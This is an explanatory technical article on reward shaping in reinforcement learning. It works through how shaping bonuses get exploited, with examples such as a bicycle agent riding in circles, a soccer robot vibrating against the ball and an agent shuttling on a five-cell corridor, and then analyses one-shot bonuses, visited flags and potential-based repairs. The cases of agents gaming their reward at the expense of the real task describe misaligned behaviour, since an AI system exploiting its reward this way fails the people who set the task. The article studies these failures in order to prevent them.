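# Repairing exploitable reward shaping with one-shot bonuses, state augmentation and annealing

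## Shaping rewards, how agents exploit them, and the repairs in question

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it more reward, which it receives as numbers. Reward shaping adds extra rewards, or bonuses, to a task so that the agent learns it faster. Sometimes the agent can earn more by collecting bonuses than by finishing the task, and it then tends to learn to collect them and leave the task unfinished. A theorem from 1999 gives a form of bonus that avoids this problem, but many engineers do not use it. Instead, they patch their existing bonuses by giving each one only once, letting the agent observe which ones it has already collected, or phasing them out during training.

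At each step the agent is in some state, meaning its situation as the learning problem describes it, and it picks an action. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions in each state. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to a terminal state that ends it. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. The return is the discounted total,

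r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and an optimal policy is one that makes the expected return as large as possible from every state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the total finite when an episode need never end, and it favours quick routes: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen. The standard theory also assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A problem of this kind is a Markov decision process.

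The base reward is the reward for the task itself, such as reaching a goal or winning a game. A shaping term is an extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning. If r is the base reward and F the shaping term, the agent trains on r + wF, where the number w is the shaping weight. An exploit is behaviour that gains shaping reward by giving up base reward.

### Why designers add bonuses, and how the bonuses misfire

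Base rewards are often sparse, giving zero at almost every step. An agent that starts by acting mostly at random may never find a sequence of actions that earns a reward, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on DoorKey-8×8, a small grid game in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. They trained agents for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and measured how often they reached the goal in the last 100. Agents trained on the base reward alone succeeded in 2.3% of those episodes, while agents given hand-made bonuses succeeded in 100% in all ten training runs.

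Few tasks benefit this much from shaping. On FourRooms, a navigation task from the same collection, agents succeeded 27.2% of the time without shaping and 17.7% with hand-made bonuses. Still, designers find it hard to pass up a bonus that gets agents to solve a task they almost always failed, and a typical bonus is very simple, such as 0.2 for picking up the key.

Agents have exploited such bonuses since at least the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal, and heading the other way cost it nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and was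 not punished for the rest. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote. Klassen (2016) quotes this passage in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

The soccer example comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the subject of Klassen's lecture of the same title. The designers rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024), the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, which earned it reward for repeated touches without having to score goals.

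Automating reward design has not removed the problem. Wang and colleagues had a large language model write shaping terms for DoorKey-8×8, and one term gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles. Its total reward was high, but its success rate was about 5%.

That gap between reward and success is the practical symptom of an exploit. Wang and colleagues used it to build an automatic warning, which fired when the mean shaped reward exceeded 0.5 while the success rate stayed below 20%. They call the rule a heuristic, not proof of an exploit, since an agent halfway through learning a task can also show high reward and little success. In a small rerun with three training runs per condition, switching the warning off raised success on another task, KeyCorridor, from 71% to 100%, apparently because the warning had been flagging bonuses that were working.

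### A five-cell corridor

A very small example shows the arithmetic behind all these cases. Murphy uses a similar line of five states to explain discounting. Here five cells lie in a row:

S – A – M – N – G

The agent starts at S and moves one cell left or right at each step. It receives a base reward of 10 for reaching G, which ends the episode. The designer worries that the agent will take too long to find G, so they mark the middle cell M as a milestone and add a shaping term of 1 every time the agent enters it. The discount factor is 0.99 and the shaping weight is 1.

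Suppose the agent is standing on M. It can go on to G in two moves, of which the first pays nothing and the second pays 10, one step later. That is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Or it can step back to A, which pays nothing, and re-enter M on the following move for a reward of 1, worth 0.99 after one step's discount. Then it can do the same again, every two steps, for ever:

0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 49.7

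Shuttling between A and M is worth about five times as much as finishing the task, although it earns no base reward. One lap delays the 10 at G by two steps, which lowers its discounted value by about 0.20, but the lap adds 0.99 in shaping reward. The agent is then back on M with the same choice and the same values, so leaving never becomes the better option.

The shuttling policy is optimal for the reward as the designer wrote it, so a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same pattern as its standard warning about careless shaping, in which an agent rewarded for reaching landmarks may circle a single checkpoint indefinitely and never reach its goal.

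### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards leave the optimal policy alone whatever the task. The designer first chooses a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. The shaping term for a move from state s to state s′ is then the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

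They proved that, with a shaping term of this form, the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original task.

The proof rests on a cancellation. Each state the agent passes through enters the discounted total twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the discounts match. Over an episode of N steps everything cancels except the two ends:

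γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy, optimal or not, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one.

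A loop earns no net shaping reward under this scheme because the agent loses on the way down whatever it gained by moving to a higher potential. Klassen's version of the bicycle problem has no discounting, a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. If a designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, one step forward and one step back together yield 2 − 1 = 1, and enough repetitions will exceed any fixed goal reward. If the 3 is instead a difference in potential, the step back forfeits it, and the round trip yields −2, as it did before shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm had already identified what was missing when they noted that they had not punished driving away from the goal.

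In the corridor, let the potential be 1 at M and 0 in every other cell. Entering M now adds 0.99 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 1. The table shows the return from M under each scheme.

| From M, the agent | Base reward only | 1 for every entry into M | Potential of 1 at M |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes straight on to G | 9.90 | 9.90 | 8.90 |
| makes one lap to A and back, then goes to G | 9.70 | 10.69 | 8.70 |
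| shuttles between A and M for ever | 0 | 49.75 | −1 |

In every row, the last column equals the first column minus 1, the potential of M. With discounting, a single lap does incur a small penalty of 0.0199, but the overall penalty is the same however the agent spends those two steps.

When episodes are finite, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer vanishes. If a clock stopped every episode in the corridor after a fixed number of steps, an agent standing on M at the end would keep the shaping reward it would otherwise lose on leaving, so it could gain by arranging to be there. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that this is the only requirement on Φ in finite episodes, and that the guarantee holds even if the designer keeps changing Φ during training.

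Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any extra reward that is not potential-based may lead to worse policies unless the designer can assume something more about the task. Parr (2024), in the lecture *Shaping*, states that for each such reward there is some task in which it changes the optimal policy. The same reward may still be harmless in a particular task. If the designer of the corridor had set the bonus at 0.1 for each entry into M, shuttling for ever would have been worth about 5, less than the 9.9 for going to G, and there would have been no exploit. But the designer would have had to check this, whereas a potential-based reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

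### Why engineers patch instead

Unsafe bonuses are still worth patching despite this theorem, because they remain common. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler, direct shaping terms that lack the guarantee, and Wang and colleagues describe most shaping in practice as heuristic bonuses tied to subgoals.

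One reason is that a good potential is hard to write. The ideal potential of a state is the return an optimal policy would earn from it. In the corridor, this is 10 at N, 9.9 at M, about 9.8 at A and 9.7 at S, but a designer can get those numbers only by solving the corridor first. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) make this point in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* and add that the potential is also hard to scale. If a sensible potential is multiplied by too small a factor, it makes no difference. If the factor is too large, the potential outweighs the base reward and slows learning, though the agent would still find the optimal policy eventually. Finding the right factor takes trial runs, which shaping was meant to save.

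The theorem does not guarantee faster learning either. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that such results establish only that the shaping term is safe. Whether it helps depends on the task, as *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) argues from a review of maze experiments. In some of these experiments, a reward based on distance to the goal led agents into local optima, where every small change looks worse. A reward based on the length of the shortest path did better. Most of the experiments did not use the exact potential formula, so they are indirect evidence about it.

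The cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe can also make it uninformative. In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) tested a toy agent that had to walk to a flag and grab it, with a potential of 0.5 at the flag's position. The agent had two episodes of experience, one walking right, towards the flag, and one walking left. The bonus for reaching the flag and the discounted penalty for leaving it cancelled exactly, so the agent's estimates at the starting point still favoured neither direction. The researchers then had a simulated robot push a box across a table. Some agents succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes under a looser scheme, which guarantees only that the agent ends up in the right place, but none did so with potential-based shaping or with no shaping. This is one experiment by researchers proposing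 the rival scheme, but it gives engineers a legitimate reason to abandon the potential form.

The other obstacle is that many bonuses reward events or novelty rather than positions. In the original theorem, Φ depends only on the current state, so it can't represent a condition like "the first time the agent picks up the key in this episode", which depends on history. Forbes and colleagues observe that nearly all exploration bonuses in the literature, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, fall outside the original theorem for this reason. Their paper extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the past, and a one-shot bonus also has a potential-based version, but an engineer with a working bonus and a looping agent will usually try something easier first.

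### Three repairs, and two things to ask of them

A one-shot bonus is a milestone bonus that the agent can receive at most once per episode, so re-entering M gives no further bonus. State augmentation adds information about the past to the state. Here it adds a visited flag, a bit that records whether the agent has already received the bonus, so that the reward again depends only on the current state and action. Annealing reduces the shaping weight w to zero during training, so that by the end the agent learns from the base reward alone.

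For each repair, it matters both whether it prevents an exploit and whether it cures one that an agent has already learned. These are easy to confuse because the theory of shaping mostly concerns optimal policies, which depend on the reward and the task but not on what an agent has already learned. Suppose the designer of the corridor finds a trained agent shuttling between A and M, and withdraws the bonus. From M, going to G is now worth 9.9 and shuttling is worth nothing. The reward no longer favours the exploit, but the agent still has the policy it learned with the bonus, and its critic, the part that estimates future reward, still holds the old estimates. If the agent keeps shuttling, this is residual behaviour, which is behaviour learned from the shaping term that continues after the term is removed.

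Most published evidence is about preventing exploits rather than curing them. When Wang and colleagues found a faulty shaping term in a short trial run, they had the language model revise it and then trained again. As they describe the procedure, the next run uses the revised reward but not the agent trained on the faulty one. A high success rate after such a revision shows that agents trained on the new reward do not learn the exploit. To test whether a repair cures an exploit, an experimenter has to change the reward for an agent that has already learned the exploit, then continue training that agent.

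## Paying a milestone bonus only once

The simplest of the three repairs keeps the milestones and their bonuses as they are. It adds a record of which milestones the agent has already reached in the current episode, and the training program checks the record before it gives out a bonus:

```
at the start of each episode:
    paid = empty set

after each step, where s' is the state the agent has just entered:
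    reward = base reward
    if s' is a milestone and s' is not in paid:
        reward = reward + w * bonus[s']
        add s' to paid
```

In the corridor, an agent that starts at S enters M on its second move and receives the bonus of 1, which is worth 0.99 after one step's discount.

| From S, the agent | Base reward only | 1 for every entry into M | 1 for the first entry into M |
|---|---|---|---|
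| goes straight to G | 9.70 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| makes one lap from M to A and back, then goes to G | 9.51 | 11.47 | 10.50 |
| shuttles between A and M for ever | 0 | 49.75 | 0.99 |

Going straight to G is now the best of the three. A lap lowers base return by 0.19 and adds nothing to offset the loss. The agent does need to know whether M still carries a bonus, which the visited flag indicates.

### How much base return a limited bonus can cost

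The one-shot rule comes with a guarantee, though a weaker one than potential-based shaping offers. Write V(π) for the expected base return of a policy π, and C(π) for the expected discounted total of shaping reward that it collects. Suppose the shaping total of every possible trajectory lies between 0 and some number B. Let π* be the best policy for the base reward alone and π′ the best policy for the base reward plus shaping. Since nothing beats π′ once shaping counts,

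V(π′) + C(π′) ≥ V(π*) + C(π*)

and therefore

V(π*) − V(π′) ≤ C(π′) − C(π*) ≤ B

The last step holds because C(π′) is at most B and C(π*) is at least 0. So the policy that is optimal with shaping loses at most B of base return, and a policy within ε of the best shaped return loses at most B + ε.

For one-shot bonuses, B is at most the shaping weight times the sum of all the bonuses, and discounting can only lower B. In the corridor, B is 0.99. The best base return from S is 9.70, so an agent that is optimal with shaping must still earn a base return of at least 8.71, which requires reaching G within 14 moves.

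The same argument applies to a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly, but the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. Shuttling earns 49.75, so B is 49.75, while an agent starting at S can lose at most 9.70. With a discount factor of 0.999, B rises to about 500, and without discounting there is no finite B. To keep the possible loss under 0.5 in this corridor, the designer could use a one-shot bonus of 0.5 but would have to shrink a repeatable bonus to below about 0.01, which may be too small to guide the agent.

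The middle of the derivation also connects this guarantee to the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. It shows that the loss is at most the difference between two policies' shaping totals. Under potential-based shaping, every policy has the same total from a given starting state, so the difference and the loss are both zero.

### Milestones off the best route

A one-shot bonus can still lead an agent astray if the milestone is not on the way to the goal. Suppose the designer takes the bonus away from M, adds three cells to the left of S, and puts the bonus at the far end:

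D – Q – P – S – A – M – N – G

The direct route from S to G takes four moves and returns 10 × 0.99³ ≈ 9.70. Fetching the bonus first adds three moves out and three back, so the agent reaches G on its tenth move and the base return falls to 10 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.14, a loss of about 0.57. The agent collects the bonus on its third move, so the bonus is discounted by 0.99² ≈ 0.98. A bonus of 1 therefore adds more than the detour loses, and the optimal policy with shaping goes to D first. The break-even bonus is 0.568 / 0.980 ≈ 0.58, and below that an agent at S does best to ignore D.

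The loss of 0.57 is well below the bound of 0.98, but the loss can come much closer to the bound. If the dead end is five cells long, a bonus of 1 still makes the trip worthwhile, and the loss is 0.93 against a bound of 0.96. At six cells, the trip is no longer worthwhile.

The break-even value also depends on where the agent is. An agent that reaches Q while exploring is one move from D, so fetching the bonus adds only two moves. From there, any bonus above about 0.19 is worth fetching. A bonus of 0.5 therefore doesn't change the best route from S, but it does change the best action at Q.

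Even a milestone on the usual route can cause a detour if the agent does not always start in the same place. In the original corridor, an agent that starts at N is one move from G. If a bonus of 1 is still available at M, the agent gets a return of 10.80 by stepping back to collect it before going to G, instead of 10 by going straight there. The same can happen in a larger task when the milestones lie along the route the designer expected and the agent finds a shortcut.

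To keep a bonus below its break-even value, the designer has to know something about the distances involved, though a rough limit may be enough. In a grid where every detour adds at least two moves and the agent is never more than 50 moves from a goal worth 10, a single bonus below 0.12 never makes a detour worthwhile. Writing down a good potential requires much more knowledge than this. But the designer still has to work out the limit, and Ng, Harada and Russell's converse theorem implies that some such assumption is unavoidable for a bonus that is not potential-based.

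### New episodes and near-duplicate milestones

The record starts empty in every episode, so every bonus becomes available again. An agent that maximises its return within each episode gains nothing from this, because that return excludes rewards from later episodes. The agent can gain from collecting the same bonuses again if the designer trains it to maximise reward per step over many episodes, or if a programming error makes the critic add the value of the next episode to the last state of the current one.

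Suppose a trapdoor at M ends the episode. An agent that enters M on its second move and drops through on its third earns 1 every three moves, or 0.33 per move. An agent that walks to G earns 11 every four moves, or 2.75 per move, so finishing is better in this corridor. If G were more than 33 moves from S, finishing would earn less than 0.33 per move, and an agent maximising reward per move would use the trapdoor to collect the bonus again.

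Designers can make this harder. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark based on the Sonic the Hedgehog video games that forbids agents from asking the environment to start a new episode early. An agent can still cut an episode short by losing a life, but its score is its average total reward per episode, so short episodes count against it. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an OpenAI agent that learned to play Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making tools. When this agent dies, it drops its items and reappears near its starting point in the same world, and the ten-minute episode continues, so dying does not give it a fresh set of bonuses.

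Near-duplicate milestones also weaken the rule, because its effect depends on what the program counts as the same milestone. If the program records exact coordinates, a robot can collect a bonus, move a millimetre and collect another. If one milestone is "has the key" and another is "has stood where the key was", a single act earns both. The program still gives each bonus only once, but B is the sum of all of them, so twenty milestones worth 1 each in a side room can outweigh a goal worth 10.

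The Minecraft reward deals with this by dividing each item's value by the maximum number of that item it rewards. It counts up to 20 planks but only one crafting table, so at 1 each the planks would together have been worth twenty times as much as the table. The designers expected that the agent might then focus on planks and neglect the table. With the division, each plank earns 1/20, and the full set earns the same as the table.

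### The same bonus as a potential

A potential-based version of the bonus removes the incentive for detours because later penalties offset the bonus. Let the potential Φ be b when the visited flag is on and 0 when it is off, and let the shaping reward be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 0.99. The agent receives 0.99b − 0 = 0.99b when it first enters the milestone. It then loses b − 0.99b = 0.01b on each later move until the final one, when the potential drops to zero and the agent loses b.

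The next table follows the direct route from S to G in the original corridor, with a bonus of 1 at M. The last column shows another payback scheme, discussed below.

| Move | One-shot bonus | Potential of 1 while the flag is on | Full bonus, with payback on the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to M | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| M to N | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| N to G | 0 | −1 | −1.02 |
| Discounted total | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

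On the trip to D in the extended corridor, the agent receives 0.99b on its third move, loses 0.01b on each of the next six, and loses b on its tenth. After discounting, the total is 0.9703b − 0.0568b − 0.9135b = 0, so the trip earns no net shaping reward and still lowers base return by 0.57, however large b is. The agent keeps a one-shot bonus, so a large enough one can always outweigh the base return lost on a detour.

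Designers can easily forget to subtract the potential when an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first gives a base reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, but the designer has assigned the first a potential of 1,000 and the second 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, leaving out the previous state's potential, which is the same for both. The agent prefers the wrong state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

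Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward to zero on the final move, and the 2017 paper explains why this does not work. The states just before the end can also differ in potential, and the agent then keeps that difference. In the extended corridor, an agent with no shaping reward on its last move would keep 0.91b from its trip to D. If b is 1, that is more than the 0.57 it loses by making the trip. The last move takes back the full bonus only if the potential at the end is zero. A state where one episode stops can keep its normal potential in episodes that pass through it.

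### Potentials that depend on the past

The original 1999 theorem does not cover potentials that depend on where the agent has been. One solution is to add the flag to the state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treats such potentials as ordinary fixed shaping over an enlarged state, so the theorem applies unchanged. The other solution is to extend the theorem to potentials that depend on history, which also covers bonuses too complicated to summarise in a few flags.

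Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert almost any bonus into a safe one. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when their whole discounted total is deducted. Their proof assumes only that the bonus at each step does not depend on what the agent does later. At any point in an episode, the final deduction will cancel every bonus still to come. It will also include the bonuses already received, but no action the agent takes now can change the present value of that part. The ranking of actions is therefore the same as without shaping.

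This scheme, shown in the last column of the table, differs from the flag potential only in the timing of its deductions. The flag potential deducts 1% of the bonus at each step and the full bonus b at the end. This scheme deducts nothing until the end, so the final deduction grows with the delay. In the corridor, the delay is two steps and the deduction is 1/0.99² ≈ 1.02 times the bonus. After 1,000 steps, it would be about 23,000 times the bonus.

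If every step brings a positive bonus and the last step brings a large penalty, the agent may at first learn to avoid the states near the end of an episode, where the goal usually is. A second, normalised version is meant to prevent this. It subtracts the average bonus from each step, so that the ordinary steps and the last step both average zero.

The experiments tested both versions on DoorKey-8×8 with a shrinking bonus. The agent's first visit to a location in an episode earned the full amount, the second earned half, the third a third, and so on. For each location, the program kept separate counts of visits with and without the key. The agents trained with PPO, and the bonus size and discount factor varied across three settings.

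| Setting | No bonus | Bonus kept | Payback, normalised | Payback, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus 0.005, γ = 0.99 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Bonus 0.02, γ = 0.995 | did not converge | 60.5 | 51.8 | did not converge |
| Bonus 0.025, γ = 0.995 | did not converge | 62.0 | 51.2 | did not converge |

The figures are average steps per episode after training, so lower is better. In the two harder settings, agents that kept their bonuses took about nine and eleven steps longer to reach the goal than agents that had them taken back under the normalised scheme. This is consistent with the bonuses rewarding detours, although this bonus never falls quite to zero and so is not strictly one-shot. The plain payback scheme has the same theoretical guarantee as the normalised one, but that guarantee concerns optimal policies, and agents trained with the plain scheme never learned to reach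 the goal in either harder setting. Agents trained with no bonus also failed in both.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found a more serious failure in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very long episodes and very rare rewards. They gave agents a bonus for unfamiliar screens. When all the bonuses were deducted on the last step, the agents never earned any base reward, which the researchers attributed to the exponential growth of that final deduction. They ran each version only once, but the arithmetic supports their explanation. They also tried a more general scheme from Forbes and colleagues' *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, which deducts each bonus after a chosen delay. A delay of one step worked best of those they tried, but over ten runs those agents still did worse than agents that kept the bonus. A short delay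 avoids the exponential growth but leaves the agent little time to benefit from the bonus. With no delay, each bonus and its deduction cancel immediately, leaving no shaping.

The paper's own method uses the critic's estimates of future base reward and future bonuses to correct a bonus only where it would change whether the agent prefers an action, so it doesn't have to cancel every bonus in full. A version that phases in this correction during training did significantly better than keeping the bonus. The paper also proves that safe shaping need not be potential-based. In the extended corridor, for example, a one-shot bonus of 0.1 at D makes the agent's shaping total depend on whether it goes there, but the trip isn't worth making from any cell.

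Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state includes everything the agent has observed since training began. A policy for this process is a learning algorithm. They prove that shaping with a potential over these histories leaves the optimal learning algorithm unchanged, and that only potential-based terms can guarantee this for every BAMDP.

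The researchers tested the theorem on a game with two slot machines, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An outer training process searched for a good strategy for ten pulls. They shaped its reward using the number of times the strategy had pulled whichever machine paid out first. When they used that count as a potential, the process found good strategies faster and still converged on the optimal one. When they added the count directly as a reward, the process settled on a strategy that stuck too firmly with the first machine to pay out, even when that happened to be the bad one.

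A second theorem in the paper covers ordinary policies, with reasoning close to the argument for B. It requires a potential that has an upper limit and never falls during training. However small an amount we choose, such a potential eventually cannot rise by more than that, and from then on shaping can give a bad policy only that small advantage. A visited flag that resets in each episode does not meet the condition, because its potential falls back to zero. Keeping the flag on for the rest of training would meet it, but the agent would then receive the milestone's bonus only once across all episodes. Lidayan and colleagues also object to taking the bonus back at the end of each episode when it rewards gathering information, since what an agent has learned keeps its value after the episode ends.

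### Capped counts, first unlocks, running maxima and checkpoints

Most environments that limit their bonuses don't subtract them later. They rely on the size and placement of the bonuses, and they differ in what they count.

The Minecraft reward limits how many of each item the agent can earn reward for. The designers worked backwards from a diamond pickaxe, the hardest tool the agent was supposed to make, and estimated how much of each material a human player would gather on the way. The agent earns reward up to that amount, such as 8 logs, 11 blocks of cobblestone and 3 iron ingots. Later items are worth more, with a base value of 1 for wood and stone, 2 for coal and torches, 4 for iron and 8 for diamond. Diamonds and diamond pickaxes have no cap, because the designers wanted the agent to keep getting them. SPEAR, a method for training language-model agents, also caps its bonus for calling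 tools.

If the agent filled every cap, the limited items would earn it a reward of 24 before discounting, and its first three diamonds and first diamond pickaxe would add another 16. A bound of 24 is too loose to rule out much, but most of the items are ingredients of the pickaxe, so an agent that collects them is usually making progress. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* describes a trap that no cap on cobblestone would prevent. The fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, leaving the crafting table behind. The agent needs a crafting table to make its next tool, a stone pickaxe, so it would have done better to pick the table up first.

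A first-unlock reward is a capped count with every cap set to one. Crafter, a survival game that Danijar Hafner released as a benchmark in 2021, gives the agent a reward of 1 the first time in each episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood. Those achievements are the task itself, so the agent has no other goal to neglect while pursuing them. The same rule is riskier when a designer uses it to guide an agent towards a goal that only some of the achievements serve.

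When progress is measured by distance, an environment can reward the agent only for going further than it has before. The official reward in the Sonic benchmark follows the character's horizontal position, so moving right earns reward and moving left loses it. Leaving a position and returning to it earns nothing overall, but some levels require the player to go back. In one stretch of the Labyrinth Zone, an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to go left and then regain the lost ground, and the agent's total reward stays below its earlier peak during that time. For two of their baseline algorithms, Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded only increases in the furthest position reached in the current episode. They report that this improved performance considerably. The change amounts to a very small one-shot bonus at every point along the level, and the bonuses add up to no more than the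 reward for the whole distance. It removes the penalty for turning back but doesn't show the agent when to do so.

Lidayan and colleagues compared similar rewards in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When they rewarded distance from the valley floor at every step, the agents learned to avoid the goal so they could keep collecting the reward. Using the current distance as a potential removed the exploit, but the agents learned no faster, possibly because the car was penalized whenever it rolled back after a climb. When the potential was a smoothed version of the greatest distance so far, agents reached the goal sooner, without the exploit. This record was kept across all of training, whereas the Sonic record resets each episode.

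A running maximum lets the agent keep its credit after losing what it gained, a weakness that matters more in tasks where progress can be undone. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), which describes agents for text-based tasks, uses both a maximum and a current score. In household tasks, it scores an exploratory branch by the largest share of the goal conditions that the agent satisfied at any point along it, and the end of a segment by the share satisfied at that moment. An agent that put a cup in the right place and then took it out again would keep its credit under the first score and lose it under the second.

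The simulated football game in *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) deals with the detour problem most directly. It divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal. The agent's team receives a checkpoint reward of 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each region in an episode, and 1 for a goal. To avoid penalising goals scored from far out, the environment adds any checkpoint rewards the team has not yet collected when it scores.

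The same rule would remove the detour in the extended corridor. An agent that went straight to G would receive D's bonus of 1 on its fourth move, discounted to 0.97. Going to D first would bring the bonus one move earlier, discounted to 0.98, but would reduce the base return by 0.57. The detour would raise the total return only if the bonus exceeded about 58, a hundred times the earlier break-even value.

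Under this rule, a team that never scores can still earn 1 by carrying the ball through all ten regions, so some incentive to pursue checkpoints for their own sake remains. That total is also the value of B, so if we ignore discounting, the policy that is optimal with checkpoints gives up at most one goal per match in expected goal difference. But the checkpoints helped two of the three tested algorithms learn considerably faster. Against the hardest opponent, agents achieved a positive average goal difference only with both checkpoints and 500 million training steps.

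Researchers still use the checkpoint reward, sometimes in much shorter games. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scenario that lasts at most 200 steps, ends as soon as the agent scores or loses the ball, and has a maximum reward of 2.0 per episode. The top-up for uncollected checkpoints is especially important in a game like this because, without it, an agent with a clear shot could sometimes earn more by first carrying the ball through the remaining regions.

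## Adding a visited flag to the state

The one-shot rule needs a record of which bonuses have already been given. If only the reward code can read this record, the agent receives different rewards for what looks like the same move. Adding a visited flag to the state lets the agent see whether a bonus is still available.

### The Markov property

The assumption that defines a Markov decision process is the Markov property. If s is the state, a the action and r the reward, it requires

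P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

so knowing the earlier history does not improve the prediction.

In the corridor, a bonus for every entry into M has this property, since moving from A to M always earns 1. A one-shot bonus lacks it if the agent sees only its cell, because the same move earns 1 on the first visit to M in an episode and 0 after that. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, argue that tasks like this may be the norm in practice, partly because people tend to describe a task as a series of milestones, each with its own reward.

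When the Markov property holds, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and most algorithms search only for policies of that kind. Without the property, even the best of these policies may perform poorly. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, give the example of a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. The best policy has to alternate, but an agent can't do this if it can't tell odd steps from even ones. Such an agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which it cannot see part of the true state.

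With a visited flag, the state becomes a pair such as (A, off) or (A, on). Moving to M earns 1 from (A, off) and 0 from (A, on), so the reward again depends only on the current state and action. The five cells give ten pairs, and an agent that starts at S can reach seven of them. It can never be in (M, off), for instance, because entering M switches the flag on.

Without the one-shot rule, the flag does not prevent the exploit. If the designer adds the flag but keeps giving the bonus for every entry, shuttling is still worth 49.7, and the agent can ignore the extra input.

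### What an agent learns without the flag

Suppose the agent learns by one-step bootstrapping, as in basic Q-learning. It values an action at the immediate reward plus the discounted value it currently assigns to the next state. Without a flag, it has a single estimate for moving from A to M, which averages the entries that earned the bonus with those that did not. If a fraction p of entries earned it, and the agent then goes on to G, the estimate is

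p + 0.99 × 9.9 = p + 9.801

Stepping back from M earns nothing and puts the agent in A, so the agent values it at

0.99 × (p + 9.801) = 0.99p + 9.703

Going on from M is worth 9.9. The agent therefore prefers to turn back whenever p is above about 0.2.

| What the agent sees | Value it gives to stepping back from M | Value of going on | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell only, p = 1 | 10.69 | 9.90 | turn back |
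| Cell only, p = 0.5 | 10.20 | 9.90 | turn back |
| Cell only, p = 0.1 | 9.80 | 9.90 | go on |
| Cell and flag | 9.70 | 9.90 | go on |

The last row is correct. An agent standing on M has already received its bonus, so a lap only delays the goal. The error comes from A, where the agent cannot distinguish its first approach to M from a return trip. This is called aliasing, where one observation stands for two different states.

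The error also compounds. Once turning back looks best, the agent uses that higher estimate as the value of M, which raises its estimate for A, which further raises its estimate for turning back. If p stayed fixed above 0.2, the estimate would climb to about 49.7p. At p = 1 this is 49.7, exactly the value of shuttling under the original repeatable bonus, so the exploit remains in the agent's estimates even though the designer has removed it from the reward.

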